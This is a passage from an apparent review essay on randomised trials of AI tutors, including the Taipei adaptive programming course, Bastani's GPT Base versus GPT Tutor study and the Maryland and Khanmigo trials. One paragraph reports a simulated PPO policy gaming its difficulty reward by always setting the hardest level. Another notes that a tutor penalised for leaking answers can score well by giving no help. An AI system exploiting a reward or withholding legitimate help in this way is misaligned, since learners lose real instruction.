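Chung and colleagues then ran a trial with a more realistic comparison. High-school students in Taipei took a five-month introductory Python programming course, with recorded lectures and homework on a web platform. All of them had the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and had instructions not to give direct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. In one group, the homework problems in each module went from easy to hard in a fixed order. In the other, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels. Typical homework had 15 problems, including at least two at each of the three harder levels,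 and students had to solve each problem before moving on.

The algorithm describes a student's progress by the number of serious attempts that the student would need to solve a reference problem. This number starts high and falls towards a floor as the student practises. After each problem, the distance to the floor shrinks by the factor

e^(−s × (1.2 + a))

where s is the student's learning speed and a is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). For a student with a speed of 0.2, an easy problem leaves 79% of the distance and a very hard one leaves 43%. Chung and colleagues thus assumed from the start that harder problems teach more.

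The algorithm can't observe a student's learning speed directly, so it keeps a list of possible profiles, taken from earlier students, and updates the probability of each. A language model reads the student's successive versions of the code and counts the serious attempts, ignoring typo fixes and layout changes. Suppose two profiles are equally likely, and one predicts three attempts at the next problem while the other predicts six. If the student takes six, the second profile's probability rises to about 76%. Another model improves the starting guess by predicting whether the student is a fast or slow learner from earlier work, including the quality of the student's conversations with the chatbot.

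The reward is 1 when the problem is at the level Chung and colleagues consider right for the student's progress, and it drops by 0.25 for each level away from that. The right level is easy until the student has covered 40% of the distance to the floor, then medium until 60%, hard until 80%, and very hard after that. They set these thresholds by hand, using a pilot study and their own teaching judgement. A student with a speed of 0.2 should get three easy problems, one medium, one hard and then only very hard ones. To choose the next problem, the algorithm simulates ten problems ahead, 50 times for each level, and picks the level with the highest average reward.

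This reward is easy to exploit. In simulations, Chung and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and it learned to set the hardest level every time. Judging by the formulas, this is because the slow learner needs only two very hard problems before that level counts as the right difficulty. A policy that sets only very hard problems would lose points on just the first two of 15 problems and score 13.75 out of 15. They had to add a penalty for setting hard problems at the start. They didn't use this policy in the trial, but it shows that a reward for suitable difficulty can quickly become a reward for difficulty itself when harder problems are better for the simulated student.

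The course ended with a two-hour handwritten exam, without digital devices. Tasks included working out what short programs would print and writing new programs. Students who had received the adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, about 35 points out of 100 compared with 32. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion relies on average yearly gains in other subjects and countries, so the difference in points is a safer guide. The exam took place within two weeks of the last module and about three months after the first, so it tested some retention as well as recent learning.

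The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. As planned in advance, Chung and colleagues left out 94 who didn't take the exam and 29 flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 final-year students, because delays meant the algorithm ran for only about half of their shortened course. That decision is reasonable, but with those students included, the effect is 0.11 or 0.12 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

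Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. This pattern fits earlier research on adaptive systems and suggests that the fixed order suited experienced students well enough.

### What the trial says about difficulty

Chung and colleagues argue that the exam result doesn't show that harder practice is better, even though students with adaptive problems got somewhat harder ones on average. They went back to the pilot study, which had assigned difficulty at random to some students, and found no significant link between average difficulty and exam scores. Harder problems seemed to help only students who had used Python before, and those were not the students who gained in the main trial.

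This check, which uses 28 students and adjusts for their schools, backgrounds and several other things, is much too small to settle the matter. The estimated benefit of raising average difficulty by one level was 0.42 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect in the trial, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could easily be zero or twice as large. Settling the matter would require a comparison group that got harder problems in a fixed order, which the trial did not have.

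Effort is a more likely cause of the gain. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for nearly all of the gain. Since Chung and colleagues didn't assign time or attempts at random, other differences between students could be responsible. If the analysis is right, the algorithm worked by getting students to practise for longer. That is an achievement in a five-month course, but a student with the fixed problems who practised for as long might have done just as well.

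The adaptive group also made more requests for explanations and fewer for answers, according to a language model that rated the chatbot conversations. Chung and colleagues separately varied the chatbot's teaching style. One version asked students to explain their reasoning, another gave structured practice and a third acted as a study partner. The style made no detectable difference to exam scores, so in this trial the choice of problem seems to have mattered more. All three versions had the same rule against direct answers, so the trial can't show whether that rule helped.

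The trial did not test spacing either. Students took the modules in order, and the algorithm chose only the difficulty of the next problem in the current module, so it could not bring back a problem about loops three weeks later. The closest thing to a human trial of a reward for spacing is still YeckehZaare and Resnick's programming course, in which students, not an algorithm, earned the points.

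## Experiments that vary how much the tutor tells

Every student's chatbot in the Taipei trial had a rule against direct answers, so the trial could not isolate the rule's effect. Testing the rule requires giving some learners an AI that provides solutions and others an AI that withholds them, then examining everyone without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

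Students in grades nine to eleven had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's material. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, the students practised on their own, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem had a close counterpart among the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

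The groups differed only in how they practised. One group had notes and a textbook. A second group, called GPT Base, also had a laptop running GPT-4, prompted to help the student solve the problem and to follow the student's instructions. The third group, GPT Tutor, had the same model prompted to give hints and never the full solution. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to the groups. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

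| Group | Score in practice | Score on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

These figures cover 839 students, and those for the AI groups are adjusted for earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, the guarded version, more than doubled practice scores, but its students did only about as well on the exam as students who had never had an AI. Practice scores alone would therefore have made both tutors look effective.

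Students using GPT Base seem to have learned less because they copied its answers. Requests such as "what is the answer?" made up 31% of their first messages about a problem. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base that question themselves, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students who followed the working should have caught arithmetic errors more easily than wrong methods, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. Wrong methods also had no detectable effect on scores on the matching exam problems, although one would expect an effect if students had learned them.

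The students didn't notice these effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse than the students without AI. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, which they hadn't, and rated the practice as more useful than the other groups did. GPT Tutor's students said they would give up 3.7 minutes more exam time to have the AI's help than the students without AI said they would, and GPT Base's students said 2.2 minutes more. Training a tutor on these opinions would have favoured GPT Tutor, the less harmful of the two, but would also have rewarded an exam improvement that did not happen.

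### What else the guarded tutor did

GPT Tutor's prompt contained detailed guidance from teachers as well as an instruction not to give solutions. For the problem of finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, teachers supplied the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a four-step method. They suggested starting with what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and warned that some students would give the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. The prompt also instructed GPT-4 to ask for the student's work before helping, to say whether a proposed answer was right, and to give more help to a student who was still stuck. GPT Base's prompt contained only the problem and a short instruction to help.

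The exam results therefore show that the tutor as a whole was better than GPT Base, but not how much of the difference came from withholding the solution. A fourth group could have helped to separate the effect of withholding from that of the teachers' notes by using a version of GPT-4 that had the notes but explained the full solution whenever a student asked.

The trial offers some evidence against the rival explanation that GPT Tutor's students did better because their tutor made fewer mistakes. Bastani and colleagues estimated how exam results varied with GPT-4's error rate on the matching practice problem. Where GPT-4 always solved the practice problem correctly, GPT Base's students still scored an estimated 3.5 points below the students without AI, and GPT Tutor's students 2.9 points above. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, but the gap between the tutors doesn't seem to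 depend on GPT-4's mistakes. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, which makes copying from them more rewarding.

### Other trials with two kinds of help

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, review 14 randomised studies in which students used an AI and then took a test without it. Several compared two forms of AI help with each other and with no AI, including Bassner et al. (2026), Hou et al. (2026), Franco et al. (2026) and Fischer et al. (2025). The table gives each form's effect on the unaided test, in standard deviations, relative to students without AI, who are included in the samples.

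| Trial | Freer help | More guided or limited help | Sample | Time of test | Effect of freer help | Effect of guided or limited help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, mathematics | GPT-4 | Hints, with teachers' notes | 839 | Same session | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Bassner, Java programming | ChatGPT | A tutor designed to support students' own work | 275 | After the exercise | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Hou, construction engineering | AI assistant | Same, with a framework for writing prompts | 95 | After the review | +0.09 | +0.86 |
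| Franco, Esperanto | ChatGPT | Same, with brief advice on using it to learn | 572 | Same session | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Fischer, microeconomics | Tutor available throughout | Tutor available after ten minutes of reading | 334 | Same session | +0.34 | +0.13 |

Bassner's and Franco's trials found no advantage for the guided form, probably because the freer form did no harm. In Turkey, GPT Tutor's advantage was that it avoided the damage GPT Base did. In Bassner's trial, students at the Technical University of Munich spent 90 minutes on one programming exercise. Both AI groups scored higher than the third on the exercise itself, but all three learned about the same amount, so there was no loss for the guided tutor to prevent. With only about 90 students in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two AIs.

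In Franco's trial, students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then about 20 minutes of practice questions. Some students with ChatGPT were given guidance on using it, but they could ignore the guidance and get direct answers. Students with ChatGPT, whether or not they were given guidance, attempted fewer practice questions than those without it. When practice time is short, even a good conversation about one question can take up the time for several others.

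Hou's result is far larger than the others, but it comes from about 30 students in each group, so the true effect could be half as large. The AI didn't withhold answers in either AI group, and the groups differed only in whether students had a framework for writing prompts. This suggests that what learners ask for matters, but a larger study found no such benefit. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught first-year programming students at the University of Toronto Mississauga to ask chatbots for explanations and hints instead of solutions. The four versions of the lesson ranged from a two-sentence reminder to an exercise in writing such prompts with automated feedback. Among the 431 students who completed the study, every version improved students' prompts, by 8 to 51 percentage points, and the improvement was still there six weeks later. Final exam scores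 didn't differ between the versions. Students may have learned how to ask for hints without doing so often enough to affect their grades, but the study measured later use only through one question about how often they had done it.

In a sixth trial, by Dai and others (2025), some Chinese tenth-graders chose the type of AI feedback they wanted on physics homework, while the system chose for others. Neither arrangement had a clear effect on the end-of-term exam. A 2026 trial by Kreijkes and others compared using AI with taking notes, though it is sometimes grouped with these studies.

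### Rewarding learners for using less help

A designer could give learners a reason to ask the AI for less instead of limiting the AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 adults in the United Kingdom who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. Those with an AI assistant got guidance on the method by default and the complete answer only if they explicitly asked.

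Some participants earned points for each correct answer: 10 if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. Other participants received metacognitive feedback, a short message after each problem describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The message also prompted them to pay attention to how well they understood the next problems, but it didn't tell them how much help to ask for. A third group received both the points and the feedback.

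| Condition | Problems on which people requested the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The feedback reduced requests for full answers and apparently improved test scores. It raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by a factor of 1.51, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 2.33, where 1 would mean no effect. Maier and colleagues count this as significant because they had planned to test only for an improvement. By the more usual two-sided standard it is not quite significant, so the result needs repeating. Feedback made little difference to whether people ever asked for a full answer, but after requesting one answer, people requested the next in 56% of cases with feedback,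 compared with 70% without it.

The points had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on test scores, and the group with points alone had the lowest average on the test. People with points used the assistant less for everything and tended to ask for less guidance, although guidance did not reduce their points. They could easily score well by avoiding all help, including useful help, just as a tutor trained with a penalty for leaking answers can score well by giving none. The points that YeckehZaare and Resnick gave their programming students worked better, perhaps because they counted towards the course grade and rewarded practice directly.

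Access to the assistant alone didn't significantly lower test scores in this experiment (62% against 65%). Fewer than 40% of people in the AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer. Having to ask may have been enough to keep most people working on the problems, even though the assistant never refused a request.

### Help that comes after an attempt

A tutor can also make learners try first and then tell them as much as they want. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested this order in an online graduate course in data science at the University of Michigan in 2023. The 97 students wrote a hint for an imaginary classmate whose code was faulty. One group worked alone, and another could open a hint by GPT-4 at any time. A third had to write a hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised their own.

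Students who got the AI's hint after their own attempt produced the best final hints, significantly better than those of students who worked alone. Of the hints written without AI, 45% identified none of the mistakes in the code, compared with 25% when the AI was available on demand and 12.5% when its hint came after an attempt. But the students who had AI were scored on work done with its help. Some revisions also made hints worse, for instance by giving away the solution as GPT-4 had done.

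A test at the end of the four-week course measured what students could do alone. Students who had worked without AI averaged 5.70 out of 10, those who had got help after an attempt averaged 5.67, and those who had got it on demand averaged 4.75. These results would be expected if early help displaces practice, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Singh and colleagues had only 55 comparable students, partly because a misprint in the syllabus led some to think the test was optional. The hint-writing was also a small part of the course, and in the first week the students who wrote two versions typically spent 28 minutes on it, compared with about 11 for the others.

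In Fischer's trial, delaying access to the AI tutor seemed to reduce students' gains, if it had any effect. Students who could use the tutor throughout gained 0.34 standard deviations, while those who first had to read alone for ten minutes gained a statistically insignificant 0.13. However, the second group had a textbook excerpt to read and no problem to attempt, so they went without help but didn't have to try to produce an answer.

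The same distinction applies to a suggestion by Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, that a tutor could make students wait 30 seconds before it shows a hint, which it argues would make them more likely to try the problem first. Some would, but others would just wait, so requiring an attempt is more direct. Contractor and Reyes mention a trial by Kim and others (2025) on a mathematics practice platform where AI tutoring became available only after students had tried each problem. Its title, *Generative AI Can Improve Performance and Engagement Without Harming Learning*, again describes an avoided loss of learning.

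Who decides when help arrives may matter too. In a 12-week chess programme that Contractor and Reyes also describe, Poulidis and others (2025) gave some students an AI that offered tips at key moments, and gave others the same tips plus help whenever they asked for it. Their paper, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, reports that the students who could ask for help learned less in the long term.

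### When learners choose how to use the AI

Many discussions of AI tutors rely on a different comparison, between people who asked the same AI for answers and people who asked it for hints. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearest examples in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They had American adults practise fraction problems online, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem's solution, so people could get it just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Anyone who got a problem wrong, with or without AI, saw the correct solution.

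In the first experiment, people who had practised with AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the others. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%), which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence. Part of the gap between the groups comes from who was excluded. Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems, but those with AI could solve the practice problems without knowing any fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment screened people with a pretest before any of them had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

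At the end of the second experiment, the participants with access to AI reported how they had mainly used it. The pretest figures in this table were calculated from the final scores and the changes that Liu and colleagues report.

| Group | People | Pretest | Final three problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 78% | 89% |
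| Had no AI | 277 | 76% | 77% |

These results don't establish that asking for answers lowered scores by 11 points or that asking for hints raised them by 5, because people chose how to use the AI. The groups in the last two rows both practised in much the same way, without AI, yet the 37 people who had it and ignored it scored 12 points higher than the other group. People who turn down free answers are probably better at fractions or more determined, which the pretest of three easy problems didn't pick up. If choice alone can produce a 12-point gap, it could also produce the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues also say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

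Maier and colleagues' data have the same problem. People who requested full answers 10 percentage points more often had 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. But people who felt less confident about the task also asked for more answers and did worse on the test. The analysis adjusts for confidence, but it can't adjust for everything that leads someone to ask for an answer.

Selection can also work in the other direction. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, students who had ChatGPT write their essays started with higher test scores than those who used it for explanations. A week later, the explanation group had kept its gains, while the essay group's gains had faded. Ability is therefore less likely to account for the difference. However, only 9% of the AI users had ChatGPT write their essays, probably fewer than ten people.

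Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) that compared developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI to developers who learned it without AI. Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Sorting them by how they had used the AI would raise the same question as in Liu and colleagues' study, because the developers who asked for explanations may have been the ones who would have learned more anyway.

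### Withholding, the attempt or the hint

Having learners attempt a problem first explains these results better than withholding answers does. In the fraction experiments, the people without AI also saw correct solutions, but only after they had submitted an answer, and this evidently didn't hold them back. Maier and colleagues' feedback seems to have raised test scores even though students could get any answer on request. GPT Tutor, the one guarded tutor with a clear advantage over its unguarded counterpart, prompted students to show their work before it helped.

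This would also explain why students with guarded tutors tend to do as well as students without AI, but no better. Students working from a textbook also have to attempt the problems themselves. A tutor that still makes students attempt the problems brings them back to that level. To take them further, it has to add something, such as a better explanation or a hint that helps them learn from a failed attempt.

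Some evidence suggests that good help can do this. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 people, learners improved by 17% with help written by ChatGPT and by 1.85% with no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains with ChatGPT's. Asher and colleagues' guiding questions also led to higher scores, though they took longer. But GPT Tutor's hints, which drew on detailed notes from experienced teachers, greatly raised practice scores without raising exam scores above those of students with no AI.

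No trial has isolated any of the three. Researchers would need to use one model to give two groups the same correct explanation, one group before attempting the problem and the other after, with equal time for both. A third group would attempt the problem and get hints but never the solution.

They would also need a later test. Apart from the chess programme, eight of these trials compared unaided scores after different forms of AI help, but only two, Dai's and Singh's, clearly gave the test on a later day. Neither found a reliable difference. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, the easier method led to higher scores after five minutes but lower scores after two days. Students who used GPT Base were already behind in the same session, which suggests that they missed the practice altogether rather than learning the material and then forgetting it. Students who used GPT Tutor did about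 as well in that session as students without AI, but nobody tested whether they still did a month later.

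## What happens when students are given an AI tutor

Comparing two kinds of AI help can't show whether either is better than none. In trials of access, researchers let some students use an AI, leave others to study as usual, and compare the results of everyone in both groups, including students who never open the tool. Unlike participants in most memory experiments, students in many of these trials also decide how long to study and how much to use the AI.

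### An unrestricted chatbot that helped

An ordinary chatbot can help people learn even if nobody has told it to withhold answers. Contractor and Reyes found this with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. In randomly chosen rooms, students could use any AI and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while students in the other rooms could not use AI. Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later, they came back and took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI. They had not been told about either in advance.

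Students from the AI rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21). The later gain is not quite significant at the usual level (p = 0.068). Their second essays were also better by 0.24 standard deviations, but that difference is not significant either. But about 30% of the students in the AI rooms never used AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

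Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI rooms broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they leave out everyone who admitted to cheating, the effect falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so cheating did not inflate the later result, though that result is less certain.

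Contractor and Reyes explain the gain by distinguishing augmentation, such as asking AI for explanations, from automation, such as having it write the essay. Augmentation helps students get more out of each minute of reading. Automation gives them less reason to study, because they can hand in a good essay without understanding the topic. In the chat logs, 61% of AI users used it only for augmentation, 9% only for automation, and 27% for both. The essays of the 9% were at first 1.50 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later they were slightly worse.

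Students chose how to use the AI, so this breakdown is descriptive, and it only partly fits the theory. On the first test, the students who did both had the largest advantage over students without AI (0.58 standard deviations), and even those who had the AI do the work were 0.29 ahead, so a tutor that refused to write anything would have refused requests from some of the students who learned the most.

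The topics were also new to these students, who had answered only 30% of the questions correctly beforehand. A clear explanation probably helped them for the same reason that worked examples tend to help beginners. The result is therefore compatible with desirable difficulties, but is a problem for any reward that counts every explanation as answer leakage.

Other experiments also show gains on average. Across the 14 studies that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, the mean effect was 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). These studies include both ordinary chatbots and tutors with rules against giving answers, so the mean does not estimate the effect of either kind alone. In many of the studies, students could choose how long to study.

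The Middlebury students had little to gain by hurrying, because they had put their phones away and could not leave until 50 minutes into the session. Most used the full 35 minutes, with or without AI. Contractor and Reyes say their findings do not imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall, and the fixed time is a good reason for that caution. At home, a student who gets an essay from ChatGPT in two minutes can spend the other 33 minutes on something else.

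On average, students from the AI rooms thought AI had raised their later test score by 3.0 points, close to the estimate of its actual effect, 3.9. Students who hadn't had AI thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5. Studying with a chatbot may correct some of people's optimism about it, although individual students' guesses could still have been far off.

### The Maryland trial

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested an AI assistant that students could ignore. The study lasted a whole term in autumn 2025 and included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers paired or grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the assistant. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations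 lower with the assistant, and participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this estimate is less certain.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used course materials the instructor selected. By default it answered questions directly. Instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about tutors that withhold answers. Of students' requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

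The paper reports that only about 15% of students with access to the assistant tried it, and that about 40% of those had a single session. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, cites these figures in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* and argues that such large effects are not believable when so few students used the tool.

A rough calculation supports Bartanen. If the assistant affected only the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15) to lower the average by 0.37. By the same calculation, their participation would have to fall by 6 standard deviations. Neither drop is plausible for students who mostly asked a few questions before an exam.

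That leaves two kinds of explanation. The assistant may have changed the behaviour of students who never opened it. Liu and colleagues suggest something like this when they point to the wider AI environment at the university. For example, an official assistant might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Or the classes may have differed for reasons unrelated to AI. Instructors mark their own students and decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online. With about 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could make a visible difference.

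Liu and colleagues don't appear to have answered Bartanen directly, but they have revised the paper. The version Bartanen criticised was titled *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The new title refers to access to a tutor, and the abstract now includes the weaker result for all courses. These changes make the claim more accurate, but they don't explain how a tool that hardly anyone used could have had such an effect. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades and much better evidence that students may ignore an AI tutor when using it is optional.

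Liu released a second study in the same month, with results that look very different. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a website where an AI helps with mathematics problems by text, voice or virtual whiteboard (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who solved fewer or none. The pupils who practised more may already have been keener on mathematics, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

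Half the pupils solved two problems a week, which is a lot for educational software. Their teachers chose and assigned the problems, whereas the Maryland students had to think of a reason to open the assistant. Still, two problems a week is not much work, and only 6% of the pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week or more.

### Guided tutors in the classroom

In two trials, Google tested AI it had designed to guide students towards answers, with teachers or tutors closely involved in both. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM drafted them and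 a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

| Support after a mistake | Same question correct on the second try | First question on the next topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Right after the chat, pupils with LearnLM were nearly 28 points ahead of pupils with hints. On the next topic, which they started without help, they were 10 points ahead. Most of the immediate advantage therefore reflected performance rather than learning. The 5.5-point difference between LearnLM and human tutors is less certain, since its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4.

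The supervising tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. Their most common reason for editing a draft (44.3% of edits) was to adjust the pace so that the questions wouldn't frustrate the pupil. LearnLM would ask pupils who had found the answer to explain how they got it, and one tutor summed up the typical reaction as "Can I go now?" The pupils therefore never experienced LearnLM's full persistence, and the trial's good results are partly due to the tutors who limited its questioning.

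The second trial took place in 48 mathematics classes in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, in late 2025. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports that teachers of half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning in about half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher prepared questions and introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons. Among the 1,763 students, those in the Guided Learning classes ended up 0.258 standard deviations ahead (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488).

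Students sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages. But the trial compared a whole way of teaching with ordinary lessons, so some of the gain could have come from pair work, the teachers' preparation or the class discussion. No group had the same lessons with a chatbot that answered freely.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation in students' starting level. If that pattern holds across the range, a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a student who started one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. One would expect this if guiding questions help only students who know enough to answer them. The LearnLM team suspects that motivation, reading ability and familiarity with computers also matter, and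 weaker students may well have had more trouble with all three.

Students used Gemini more than the researchers had expected. The researchers had asked for 12 hours per class, and 69% of students reached that total, whereas take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%. As part of the lesson, students opened Gemini and had a partner to talk to.

### How pupils used Khanmigo

Scheduling time for an AI tutor doesn't guarantee that pupils will talk to it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two years. The schools already had daily sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. In randomly chosen grades, these pupils practised on Khan Academy, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not supply answers. Those in the other grades had their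 usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software without a chatbot.

The Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year, or 0.08 in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 for pupils who took part throughout the second year. They believe most of the gain came from the practice itself. Each hour on the platform raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found an hourly gain of 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classes that used it most efficiently.

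The second year's message records also make it hard to give Khanmigo much credit. Almost every pupil (96%) messaged it at least once, but the typical pupil did so on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Pupils don't need a tutor for mistakes they can correct alone, so the other 83% aren't all missed opportunities, but the content of the messages is more discouraging.

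| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short answer to its question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

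A student who replies only "48" may be lazy or may have worked carefully on paper. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a tutor which keeps asking questions will naturally get short answers. Only about one student message in seven contained the kind of reasoning that Macina and colleagues' simulated student gave when asked. In one conversation, which Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, Khanmigo asked about the rows and columns of a rectangle and the pupil wrote, "just give me it I already got it wrong".

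To make it easier to start a conversation, Khan Academy had Khanmigo open automatically shortly after the page loaded, starting at the end of January 2026. This made no detectable difference to how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy's leaders have since acknowledged that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students, and a later redesign keeps it active throughout practice. According to Chalkbeat, the founder, Sal Khan, said the trial showed "how much motivation matters".

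Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less in a Stanford University study of about 350 elementary-school pupils in two districts. They were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week but, according to LA School Report, averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Some of the children had a human helper for encouragement and technical support. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that these children were no more likely to log on. Oreopoulos and Low say the helpers increased use of the platform overall but didn't improve achievement.

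### Homework at home

Pupils who ignore a tutor in class may still use AI heavily at home, where they can choose a tool that gives answers. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China, using up to 30 months of homework scores, homework times and monthly exams taken without AI. By June 2025, about 80% of the students said they used AI, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

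These students were not assigned to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in each student's results after they started using it with the change over the same months among students who never did. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but exam scores had fallen by 20%. Losses on the high school and college entrance exams reached 24% and 18% respectively, but only after about two years, so an experiment lasting a week or a term could miss much of the harm.

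Most of the loss occurred among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework much faster than even the fastest students without AI. The remaining AI users spent as long on homework as students without AI and did about as well in exams, but got higher homework scores. This suggests they probably were using AI, perhaps to check or explain their work.

These results call for some caution. The method assumes that, without AI, both groups of students would have followed the same path. If some students turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, part of their decline would look like an effect of AI. The students who kept up their homework time may also have been more conscientious, although their earlier achievement was similar. A fall of 20% in six months is also very large. It equals 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, or roughly half that when measured within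 single subjects. However, the percentage is close to the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found in their randomised experiment, which makes it easier to believe.

The effect may also be shrinking. Five months of AI use was associated with a loss of about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% by mid-2025, perhaps because students or teachers had begun to adapt.

### When learners can leave

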